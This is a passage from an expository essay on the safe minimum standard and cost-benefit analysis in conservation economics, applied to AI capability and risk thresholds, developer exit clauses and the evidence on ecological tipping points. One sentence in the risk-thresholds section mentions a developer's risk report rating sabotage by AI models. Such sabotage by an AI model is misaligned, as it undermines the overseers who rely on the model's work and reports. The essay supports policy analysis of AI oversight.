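One weakness of the comparison with insurance is that a homeowner who pays the premium also collects after a fire, while people alive today would pay to protect a species mainly for people not yet born. Bishop accepted this. He called how much one generation should give up for later ones "inherently a social decision", and he did not think economists could make it for everyone else.

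### The California condor

Bishop applied the rule to the California condor, whose population fell from about 60 in 1972 to about 50 in 1977. The birds needed undisturbed nesting sites and a supply of dead animals to eat. Their last major nesting area, in the mountains north-west of Los Angeles, also looked promising for oil and gas, but drilling there would almost certainly have wiped them out.

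The main cost of saving the condor was therefore leaving oil in the ground. Bishop argued in 1972 that this cost was much less than the value of the oil, because companies could produce oil elsewhere. If a barrel cost $6 to produce in the condor's range and $8 somewhere else, protecting the bird would cost $2 a barrel.

By 1977 Bishop had estimated the total cost at about $3 million a year, most of it from forgone oil development. He thought this was probably too high. He had assumed that oil would stay at around $10 a barrel, and if the price rose, the oil left in the ground would become more valuable. He also had not subtracted the benefits of keeping the land wild, such as hiking and scenery. He saw no need to estimate them, because $3 million was only about 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

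He left the decision to society but made clear that he did not think this was a large sacrifice. The chewing-gum comparison makes it easy to agree, because it spreads the cost over the whole country. The sacrifice would look different to an oil worker in Ventura County. Almost any local cost is small next to national spending, so the comparison is little help in judging whether the people who bear the cost can afford it.

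Another economist had asked about the combined cost of saving every other endangered species as well. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive to save because it lived above potential oil fields, and that most species would cost much less. This is plausible, but he did not give a total.

The condor was also an awkward test of a rule that relies on early action, because the population had shown no clear response to existing measures and Bishop warned that it might have entered its critical zone. The $3 million a year would give the condor only a chance of survival.

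### Two games with opposite answers

In 1991 Bishop and the economist Richard Ready found a deeper problem with minimax. They described two games that both seemed reasonable models of an endangered species, and showed that minimax led to opposite conclusions in them.

In the insurance game, people know that a species holds the cure for a disease, but they don't know whether the disease will ever strike. With the same numbers as before, the losses match the first table, and minimax favours protecting the species. In the lottery game, people know that the disease will strike, but they don't know whether the species holds the cure. The losses, again in millions of dollars, become:

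| | Species holds the cure | Species holds no cure | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect it | 20 | 320 | 320 |
| Let it die out | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Minimax now favours letting the species die out. Protection might prevent the whole loss, but in the worst case people suffer the disease and have also paid $20 million for a useless species.

The economist Dennis Palmini replied in 1999 that people should minimise their greatest possible regret instead. Regret is the difference between what they lose and what they would have lost if they had known the truth and chosen accordingly. The rule favours protecting the species in both games, because the greatest regret from protecting it is $20 million, spent without any benefit, while the greatest regret from letting it die out is $280 million. In these games, the rule favours protection whenever it costs less than half of the possible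 loss, so nobody would have to spend $299,999,999 to avoid losing $300 million.

The regret rule removes the contradiction between the two games, but Seidl and Tisdell thought it still left too much open. Somebody has to choose the game and the rule, and the rule cannot be applied without estimating losses that nobody can measure. They concluded that game theory could not provide the foundation Bishop had wanted, and that society would have to decide how cautious to be.

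### When nobody can list the outcomes

Bishop and Scott defend caution on different grounds. If an economist who has no odds treats every outcome as equally likely, the answer depends on how she counts them. Suppose a new dam will cool a river, perhaps too much for a rare fish to spawn there. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is one half. But the fish could survive in two ways, because the water might stay warm enough or the dam might create a new spawning ground downstream. Counting these separately gives three outcomes and lowers the chance of extinction to a third, although nobody has learned anything new about the river.

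In 1972, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, under a few reasonable assumptions, a rational person who knows nothing about the odds should look only at the best and worst outcomes of each option. Minimax, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, meets this condition. So does the opposite rule, which chooses the option with the best possible outcome. The result therefore shows that caution can be rational, but it doesn't give people who prefer another rule a reason to be cautious.

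Real decisions are harder still, because people cannot list all the possible outcomes. Before anyone discovered penicillin, nobody could have included "a mould that cures infections" among the things the world might lose. Bishop and Scott call this condition "nescience". Ordinary calculations of risk don't work under it, and neither does minimax, since nobody can pick out the worst item on an incomplete list. They suggest using the safe minimum standard as a rule of thumb, which people with limited knowledge and time need in order to decide anything. They admit that they have mostly described the problem, not solved it.

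Critics doubt that the losses are large enough to justify even a rule of thumb. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one additional species was worth about $33,000 to drug research, less than the cost of protecting the condor for a week. They put the cost of losing a quarter of all species at $111 billion, or about 0.01 percent of the world's projected economic output.

Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate covers only medicines and leaves out crops, energy and the services that living things provide, such as keeping soil fertile. It also assumes that one drug can usually replace another, and a later paper by the same two economists found that the value of a species depended on assumptions like this. Finally, it discounts future losses by 3 percent a year, so a dollar of harm a century from now counts as about five cents today. These are good reasons to distrust the figure,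 but they do not show that the true one is large. The argument for the standard is still that it is worth accepting a modest cost to guard against a loss of unknown size.

### A searching decision

If calculation cannot settle when to exceed the limit, the procedure for exceeding it matters more. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer proposed in 1995 that the standard could yield to other concerns, but only after "a serious and searching decision process". Under ordinary cost-benefit rules, they wrote, giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. They wanted to keep biodiversity out of such routine trades. They also argued that three major schools of ethics, which disagree about much else, all support considering such a standard for the sake of future generations.

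Farmer and Randall's second paper, published in 1998, considered an economy on course to exhaust a resource that people need for a decent life, and explored how a community might agree on a standard through discussion. In 1997, Bryan Norton and Michael Toman made a related proposal to leave decisions with small or short-lived effects to markets and ordinary regulation, and to send decisions with large, irreversible effects to public debate.

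Bishop and Scott describe the standard as a "soft constraint". Economists would first assume that society will keep to the limit and work out the cheapest way of doing so. This would show what the present generation would have to give up to spare later ones the risk. Citizens and their representatives could then decide whether to accept that cost. The limit is useful even to people who may end up rejecting it, because they have to consider the cost first.

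A soft constraint can still be demanding if people have to justify exceptions carefully. Bishop and Scott find a model in the law of trusts, under which one person manages property for another. American courts have long expected trustees to take fewer risks than business people take with their own money, and to put preserving the property ahead of increasing it. Trust law fits the problem better than insurance does, because the people who decide are not the people who will suffer if they are wrong.

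### What later writers left out

Seidl and Tisdell complain that economists simplified Ciriacy-Wantrup's idea until it looked like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Some later writers assumed scientists could calculate the tipping point, so that a society could safely go right up to it. Ciriacy-Wantrup had described an uncertain zone because he did not think scientists could calculate that point. Other writers kept the standard only as a warning that a more careful cost-benefit study was needed.

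They also thought economists had neglected institutions. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted researchers to begin by studying the laws, taxes and habits that lead people to deplete a resource, since changing those might be the cheapest way to protect it. In his circular, he explained that high interest rates and fixed debts could force farmers to wear out their soil even when they knew better. If a government changes the terms of farm loans, it may lower the cost of conservation enough that nobody needs an exception.

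Seidl and Tisdell raise a more serious doubt, which is that the standard may no longer be cheap to meet. In the 1950s most conservation problems were local, and Ciriacy-Wantrup could assume that most uses of resources were already within safe limits. Human pressure on the environment is now much greater, and the problems are often global. If the standard is no longer cheap, people will ask to use the exit clause more often, so the clause matters far more than it did when Bishop wrote about the condor.

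### Who decides that a cost is intolerable

Bishop left the decision to "established institutions", and Randall and Farmer asked for a searching process without making any one body responsible for it. For endangered species, American law does name a body. Since 1978, a committee has had the power to exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. Without such a body, the most powerful person involved can call any cost they find inconvenient "unacceptably large".

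The German economist Ulrich Hampicke asked *for whom* a cost is unacceptable. Seidl and Tisdell report that he had in mind poor countries, where protecting a forest may deprive a farmer of a living. Richer people may be able to cover the total cost easily, in which case it is intolerable only because nobody has offered to share it. Hampicke concluded that many apparent conflicts between present and future generations are really about how to divide wealth today. By this reasoning, an official should ask whether compensation would make the limit bearable before agreeing to exceed it.

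The exit clause can also reward delay. If the standard becomes more expensive to meet over time, those who wait can claim that the cost has become intolerable. A developer who builds half a dam before checking the river for rare fish has a much stronger case for an exemption than one who checks before building. A fair procedure would have to give less weight to costs that people brought on themselves.

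Like the council beside the lake, an official who considers each request separately may grant a series of reasonable exceptions that together destroy what the limit was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to keep a running total of the exceptions granted.

Decision-makers also need to know who must prove what. Seidl and Tisdell argue that the safe minimum standard reverses the burden of proof, so that people who want to use up a resource must show that they will not cause irreversible harm. A common objection is that nobody can prove complete safety. Seidl and Tisdell answer that courts separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof. A law can require a company to make its case without requiring certainty, as long as it also specifies how strong the evidence must be.

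Seidl and Tisdell were cautious about setting the limit through public discussion. People differ in what they believe about nature and in how much risk they will accept, and some of those who stand to lose, including future generations, have no part in the discussion. Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues took this objection furthest in *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making* (2016), arguing that the cost clause lets the present generation judge the matter by its own economic interests and therefore fails to treat generations equally.

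They proposed returning to a strict standard and using planetary boundaries to set it. Economists would weigh costs and benefits within the boundaries but never accept crossing one in exchange for other benefits, just as employers try to keep wage costs down without using slaves or children. To justify this, they add up the welfare of all generations, weighting each equally. They compare a world that stays within the biodiversity boundary with one that crosses it and, some generations later, can no longer support healthy human life. Over enough generations, total welfare must be higher in the first world, whatever future people turn out to want.

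The argument works only if crossing the boundary leads to collapse. Scientists place planetary boundaries short of expected disaster, so crossing the extinction boundary might do enormous harm or very little. The comparison is a good reason for a hard cap at the tipping point itself, but nobody knows where that is. A society that sets its limit further from danger has more reason to keep a way of relaxing that limit.

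### An AI threshold with an exit

A capability threshold modelled on the safe minimum standard would default to restraint. If tests suggested that a model was near the threshold and the developer could not show that its safeguards were adequate, the developer would have to stop, even if nobody had proved the model dangerous. This matters in AI because developers face something close to complete ignorance. They have to consider how people with unknown plans might use abilities that nobody has seen before.

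The developer could still ask for an exception, but it would have to concede that a serious danger remains and argue that holding back would be worse. A developer that shows its safeguards are good enough meets the limit and needs no exception. The burden of proof would lie with the developer in both cases, and the policy would set in advance how strong the evidence must be.

Such a policy would also name the person or body that decides. OpenAI's 2023 framework left most decisions to the company's leaders. They know the technology best, but most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. That puts them in the position of trustees, whom the law expects to be more careful than owners. An outside body, or at least one with no financial stake in the release, could better judge whether a cost was intolerable to society or only to the company.

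Finally, the decider would publish a reason for the decision. The exit clause that METR proposed in 2023 met part of this requirement, since it required developers to admit that their work was no longer safe. The decider would also explain what the halt would cost, who would bear that cost, and why no less costly remedy would do, and could do so without revealing how to misuse the model.

Bishop counted only the delay in extracting oil as a cost of protecting the condor, because oil left in the ground is still there later. Pausing a model usually postpones its benefits without destroying them, so a company likewise should not count the model's entire value as the cost of waiting. The comparison fails if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, which is why several companies have written exit clauses that depend on what their competitors do.

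It is unclear whether restraint in AI can be as cheap as Ciriacy-Wantrup expected it to be in conservation. Halting a leading developer's main product would cost far more than $3 million a year. But his claim was about acting early, and a developer can write its tests and build its safeguards before it trains a model, when no customers or investors are waiting for it. A developer that leaves this work until the model is finished will find the cost of stopping much harder to tolerate.

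## The case for weighing costs and benefits at the margin

Economists who prefer to weigh costs against benefits agree that some losses are terrible and permanent, but they object to setting a limit without considering the cost of staying within it. They think an official should add protection in small steps, as long as each step is worth more than it costs.

### What a limit implies about prices

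Suppose a state lets a factory put up to 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river. The factory pays nothing for the harm those 100 tonnes do and cannot buy permission to exceed them, so the limit in effect sets an infinite price on any further harm. The harm to a river rarely jumps like that at a single point. The factory should have some reason to avoid the 90th tonne if it kills fish, and it is hard to see why the factory should close to prevent the 101st if that would kill only a few more.

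The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the consequences of an infinite price with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Anyone who puts an infinite value on preventing ruin would have to pay, even if the chance of a collision were one in ten billion or far smaller. Nordhaus used the example to criticize a formula economists use for human welfare, but it applies equally to a hard cap.

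Money spent on reducing one danger can't be spent on reducing another. Suppose a county spends $20 million a year to meet a strict limit on a chemical in its water, and the last $10 million prevents one death. If safer road junctions would prevent a death for every $1 million, the county could move that $10 million to its roads and save ten people instead of one. Leaving the money where it is means nine more deaths a year, although nobody decided to sacrifice those people. This argument depends on the county actually spending the savings on roads, and it is much weaker if the money goes back to whoever was polluting the water.

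### Putting caution into the sum

Supporters of fixed limits often say that cost-benefit analysis fails under uncertainty, as Bishop argued for endangered species. Economists answer that the analysis can include caution.

Cost-benefit analysis can give extra weight to disasters by accounting for risk aversion. A loss hurts more when it leaves people poor, and a common model assumes that each halving of income hurts twice as much as the one before. If a country has an income of 100 and faces a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cut its income to 10, its average loss is 0.9. Under this model, the country should be willing to pay about 8.3 to remove the danger, roughly nine times the average loss.

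The other way is to count the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists even for someone who is not risk-averse.

The standard illustration is a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose farmland would be worth $50 million in each of two periods. The intact forest is worth $30 million in the first period, but nobody knows its value in the second. There is a 40 percent chance that researchers will find something in it worth $120 million, and a 60 percent chance that it will be worth only $10 million. By the second period, the government will know which. Its choices, in millions of dollars, are:

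| Decision today | First period | Second period | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the forest | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Protect it for good | 30 | 120 or 10 | 84 |
| Keep it for now, then decide | 30 | 120, or clear it for 50 | 108 |

An analyst who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest. Waiting is better than committing to either option now, because the government can still clear the forest if it proves worthless but could never bring it back if it proved valuable. Waiting is worth $8 million more than the better of the two immediate commitments, and this difference is the quasi-option value. If the government had to commit today, it should protect the forest only if the chance of a valuable find were above 55 percent, but if it can wait, a 29 percent chance is enough to justify putting off clearing.

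So irreversibility can justify a good deal of restraint even without a fixed limit. But waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people could learn about the forest only by clearing it, a government that waited would learn nothing, and it might do better to clear a small part first.

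Quasi-option value can also favour delaying protection. A government that spends heavily on pollution controls may be unable to recover the money if they prove unnecessary. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued another year of learning about the improvements at more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements themselves. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. There are too few studies to say which result is typical.

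### A price or a cap

People who weigh costs and benefits can still support caps. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a cap is a better tool than a price, such as a pollution tax. He thought most economists vaguely preferred prices, though their own theory did little to support that preference.

Suppose a regulator wants cleaner air. It can order firms to do a set amount of cleaning, or it can pay them a fixed price for each unit (a tax on each unit of pollution works the same way). If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, both methods would produce the same result. In practice, it has to choose before it knows what cleaning will cost. An order makes the amount of cleaning certain but not the cost. With a price, firms clean until the next unit would cost more than they earn from it, so they clean less if it turns out to be expensive.

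Neither method gives the ideal result once the true costs are known. Weitzman's formula shows which comes closer on average:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

- Δ is the average advantage of the price over the fixed quantity, in money. If it is negative, the fixed quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, which measures how wrong the regulator is likely to be about the cost of one more unit of cleaning.
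- C″ is how fast the cost of each further unit rises as firms clean more.
- B″ is how fast the benefit of each further unit changes. It is negative, because the first units of cleaning do the most good. A large negative number means that harm gets worse steeply as the air gets dirtier.

If σ² is 4, C″ is 2 and B″ is −1, the advantage of the price is 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8, or 0.5. If B″ is −5 instead, the advantage is 4 × (−5 + 2) / 8, or −1.5, so the fixed quantity is better.

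The result combines two effects. A price saves money because firms clean less when cleaning is expensive and more when it is cheap, but it also makes air quality vary, which does harm.

| | Saving from flexibility | Harm from varying air quality | Advantage of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle damage (B″ = −1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steep damage (B″ = −5) | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

When damage rises steeply, a cap works better than a price because cleaning up one unit too little does much more harm than cleaning up one unit too much does good. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Nobody would offer a price for flights and wait to see how many planes turned up, since too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless.

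The formula includes the regulator's uncertainty about costs but not its uncertainty about benefits, because uncertainty about benefits makes both methods perform worse by the same amount unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. Supporters of a cap therefore have to argue that harm rises steeply, since not knowing how much harm pollution does is no reason in itself to prefer a cap.

Other parts of Weitzman's analysis favour caps. When damage rises very steeply, or when the cost of each further unit hardly rises, a price can go disastrously wrong, while a cap does equally badly only in rare conditions. He also noted that prices are impractical where officials cannot measure the harm continuously but can run a cheap pass-fail test. The pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required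 equipment. Similarly, AI regulators cannot measure the danger a model adds each day, but they can check whether its developer has put a particular safeguard in place.

Later work has extended the comparison. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each government can still use the original test to choose its tool when pollution crosses borders, provided that the governments' uncertainties are independent. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, found that the balance changes when governments revise their policies and firms can trade permits over time, because firms' expectations of later prices then determine today's price.

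A cap of this kind still differs from the hard caps that planetary scientists propose. Weitzman's regulator sets the cap by balancing expected costs against expected benefits, and would set a looser one if cleanup were expected to cost more. His mathematics also assumes smooth curves and fairly small surprises, so it is little help with a system that might collapse.

### When the worst case dominates the sum

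Weitzman himself later made the best-known argument that cost-benefit analysis can fail when catastrophes are possible. Suppose that each disaster is ten times as bad as the last and a hundred times rarer. Each then adds a tenth as much to the average loss as the one before, and an analyst can safely stop counting after a few. But if each is ten times as bad and only five times rarer, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the odds of extreme outcomes fall this slowly.

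In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that people should expect fat tails when they know little. Rare events leave few records, so experience can never establish their odds precisely. If people are also risk-averse and the possible damage has no known upper bound, the expected loss is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. He still wanted economists to weigh costs and benefits, but also to admit that their estimates for such cases might be "arbitrarily inaccurate".

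His follow-up, *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman, 2010), shows how large the inaccuracy could be. He compared three probability curves that matched over the likely range of warming and differed only in their tails, so they would be hard to distinguish using ordinary observations. With greenhouse gases held at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 12 degrees of warming was about 0.75 percent on the curve with the fattest tail and about one in ten billion on the curve with the thinnest.

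The damage is just as hard to estimate. Many climate economists used a formula in which 12 degrees of warming would reduce the world's consumption by about a quarter, while Weitzman proposed one in which the same warming would reduce it by 99 percent. At 2 or 3 degrees, the range for which economists have some evidence, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

The choice between the two damage formulas can matter more than the discount rate. At 6 percent a year, a dollar of harm 150 years from now counts as about a hundredth of a cent today. With the older formula, a distant catastrophe therefore adds almost nothing to the total, and letting greenhouse gases rise to 1,000 parts per million looks no worse than holding them at 400. With Weitzman's formula and the same discount rate, holding them at 550 rather than 750 is worth about 41 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman called this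 a toy model and chose the steep damages himself, but it shows that an analyst can get almost any answer by changing assumptions that nobody can check.

Weitzman also argued that the value of learning does not justify waiting to cut emissions. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. By the time people learned that they had emitted too much, they could not lower the concentration quickly enough.

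Nordhaus replied that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail must be very fat, and losing the last of one's income must be infinitely bad. He suggested a practical test based on building near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners keep houses 100 metres from the fault to guard against the worst earthquake in a century, then repeat the calculation for the worst in a thousand years, ten thousand, and so on. Rare events matter but ordinary analysis still works if the safe distance levels off, whereas the analysis has no answer if the distance keeps growing. Nordhaus found no convincing case where it keeps growing. He also noted that a catastrophe nobody can prevent should not affect the choice of policy, however bad.

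He is right that the theorem does not make every remote danger infinitely important. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, that a finite answer may depend almost entirely on guesses about the tail. Remedies require the same guesses, because they can also carry a small chance of catastrophe. Weitzman raised this about nuclear power and geoengineering, and opponents of pausing AI development make a similar argument.

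### Risk thresholds for AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes, though he thought climate change more worrying than any of them. Fifteen years later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI asked in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) whether developers could limit AI risk by its probability, as aviation regulators do. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide not to release a model if the release would add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a set amount of damage.

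Other industries already have such numbers. American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This approach combines a hard cap on risk with weighing costs and benefits below it.

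Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds over capability thresholds. With risk thresholds, a company can measure the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. With capability thresholds, it may accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Developers also tend to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster and neglect how likely it is to do so, which can make their capability thresholds too strict.

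The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose a model could help cause an attack that kills a million people. If it raises the annual probability of such an attack by one in a thousand, the expected toll rises by a thousand deaths a year. If it raises the probability by one in a million, the expected toll rises by one. There are few past incidents to help choose between these estimates, and the relevant knowledge is split between governments, which hold much of the intelligence about attackers, and companies, which know what their models can do. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Regulators could ask different experts to judge different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert controls the final estimate.

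For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to start with a few scenarios and to define thresholds precisely enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

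Even a perfect estimate would not show how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill a thousand people, the maximum yearly probability that different industries and countries accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the limit for AI, since companies would otherwise set it for everyone else.

### Marginal risk

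A developer can estimate its model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what would exist anyway, rather than the total danger from AI. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding this one may protect nobody.

The risk a model adds depends on the starting point used for comparison. This could be a world without AI, the world with today's models, or a world that also contains the models competitors will probably release next year. Koessler and colleagues warn that the last choice could lead every company to act recklessly because it expects the others to do so. Small additions also accumulate, as they did when the council approved farms beside the lake one at a time. If twenty releases each add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add two percentage points.

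Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives marginal risk a formal role. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the version in force from July 2026, it says that it cannot promise this alone. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, and believes that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need to approve it.

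Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) addresses the problem of accumulation by also considering how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Its summary rates four dangers in words, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that the company's work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Nobody outside the company can repeat that test from the ratings, because "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

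The report does give a number when it explains which kinds of sabotage by AI models matter most, namely those that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. But this is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. Koessler and colleagues similarly observe that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

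A company that counts only the marginal risk of its model should, to be consistent, count only the marginal benefits too. If rivals would supply the danger anyway, they would probably also supply many of the medical and economic benefits.

### What a delay costs

People who favour weighing costs and benefits also want to count the harm a pause would do. Oil left in the ground to protect the condor can still be extracted later, but if an AI model would help researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

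The other cost is that cautious developers would fall behind, as METR warned. Anthropic argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The argument also assumes that the developer making it is more careful than the rest, which every developer has reason to believe about itself.

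Each of these arguments needs a number, and as of 2026 none of those numbers is reliably known.

| Argument | Number it needs | What people have in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is below an acceptable level | The yearly chance and size of each harm, and an agreed limit | Uncertain estimates and no agreed limit |
| The model adds little risk | The chance of harm with and without the model | Test results, comparisons with rivals and ratings in words |
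| Delay costs lives | Lives the model would save during the pause that other models would not | Plausible cases but no reliable total |
| Delay cedes ground | How much of its lead a developer would lose, and how much that would raise the risk | Informed judgement |

Weighing can still be useful without these figures, because an analyst can work out how large an unknown number would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a six-month pause would cause 5,000 deaths by delaying treatments that save 10,000 people a year, but might prevent a catastrophe that would kill 10 million. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 2,000. That depends largely on what the developer does during the six months. If researchers build a safeguard or learn whether the model is dangerous, the pause could easily lower the chance by that much. If they learn nothing,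 the developer faces the same decision six months later.

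## Whether harm jumps at a threshold, and whether the threshold can be found

The case for a fixed limit is strongest when harm jumps at a tipping point, or threshold, that people can roughly locate. Since the first planetary boundaries appeared in 2009, ecologists have argued about how well nature fits that description. Few of them doubt that a lake or a coral reef can tip, but they disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone can find the tipping point early enough to use it.

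### A search through 4,601 measurements

The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand led the largest attempt to find out whether environmental harm jumps at a detectable threshold. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, he traces the idea for the study to conversations twenty years earlier. His and his colleagues' experiments mostly showed gradual responses, yet environmental policies relied on fixed thresholds.

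He decided to use meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of the same question. One experiment might warm a patch of grassland by two degrees and measure how its growth changes. A meta-analysis collects many such results for different amounts of warming, including more warming than grasslands have experienced so far. If ecosystems tip at some level of pressure, the results above that level should look different from those below it.

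Hillebrand's team found 979 candidate papers, of which 162 met its criteria and 24 supplied usable data. The team divided the data into 36 meta-analyses, with 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertilizer, fishing and species loss. The data came from field experiments and field observations. The team then ran three statistical tests and published the results in 2020.

| What the team looked for | What it would suggest | Found in |
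| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses that change with the strength of the pressure | The pressure matters, whether gradually or suddenly | 23 of 36 |
| A marked change in how widely responses vary | Some ecosystems may have tipped while others have not | 8 of 36 |
| Responses that fall into two separate groups | Ecosystems have two alternative states | 0 of 36 |

Five of the eight cases in the second row were poor evidence of a tipping point. In three, responses became more variable only at the strongest pressure, and in two they became less variable as the pressure grew. That left three cases out of 36: the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertilizer on microbial respiration.

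In the pooled data, responses became clearly more varied only in the top 3.5 percent of the range of pressures. Pressure that strong will transform any ecosystem, so we learn little about tipping points from this. More surprisingly, some ecosystems changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures.

Reviewers objected that failing to find tipping points does not prove that none exist. The team then ran its three tests on artificial datasets in which it knew whether there was a tipping point. The tests worked well on clean data, but two of them soon missed tipping points as random variation increased. Many of the other 33 meta-analyses could therefore contain undetected tipping points. Hillebrand thought this strengthened his conclusion, because a manager cannot base a limit on something that thousands of measurements fail to reveal.

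Combining data from many ecosystems can also hide their tipping points. Suppose a hundred lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at a hundred different levels of pollution. The share of murky lakes will then rise smoothly as pollution increases. The study is therefore better evidence against setting one limit for many ecosystems than against setting a limit for a single well-studied lake.

### What each side conceded

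In 2021, four defenders of "safe operating spaces", the ranges of pressure that stay within limits such as planetary boundaries, replied. They made the same point about combining ecosystems and argued that researchers had already documented sudden shifts in many places. They conceded that most of this evidence was gathered after the shifts had happened, and that it was hard to predict where a particular ecosystem would tip. But they thought managers should still allow for tipping points, since an ecosystem that has tipped may not recover. They also argued that a safe operating space does not need a tipping point. Managers could base it on how much an ecosystem varied in the past, or on the level of pressure at which damage usually becomes unacceptable, which Hillebrand's data could help them find.

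Hillebrand's team agreed that tipping points exist and that people can set limits without them. They doubted that the documented cases showed how common tipping points are, because studies that find a dramatic shift are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing unusual. The two groups also disagreed about experiments in which people avoided overusing a shared resource once they knew it had a tipping point. Hillebrand's team answered that the participants knew in advance that the tipping point existed and what they would lose by crossing it, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know.

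Longer records give the defenders more support. A *Special feature* on ecological resilience drew on sediments and other long-term evidence and found several cases of ecosystems reorganising in response to outside pressure. Hillebrand's experiments rarely lasted more than tens of generations of the organisms involved, so they could have missed slow shifts. His team had anticipated this objection and saw no strong reason why tipping should become more common over longer periods. They also pointed out that nobody could disprove the theory if its supporters could always ask for more time.

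Part of the disagreement comes from people studying different things. According to *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, ecologists reach different conclusions depending on whether they study a reef or a planet, and whether they use models or field data. A manager responsible for one reef should give more weight to what has happened on similar reefs than to an average over 36 meta-analyses.

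### Whether local shifts add up to a global one

Even if many ecosystems tip, the planet as a whole may not. In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) argue that a global tipping point is more likely if ecosystems on different continents respond alike, if the pressure on them is similar everywhere, or if changes in one place spread quickly to others.

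Changes in one region can damage ecosystems far away. Farms in the western United States fed migrating snow geese so well that the growing flocks badly damaged parts of the Arctic where they spent the summer. But Brook and colleagues found few links this strong between continents. They examined climate change, land use, habitat fragmentation and species loss, and concluded that none was likely to push life on land past a tipping point all at once. They expected fairly smooth change at the global scale, made up of many local shifts. Their argument does not cover ice sheets, for which scientists have better evidence of tipping points.

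Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, attacked the limit on extinctions more directly. When Polynesian settlers reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago, they wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for that decade would have been exceptional. The three ecologists saw no reason why losing species found only on those islands should make the planet collapse.

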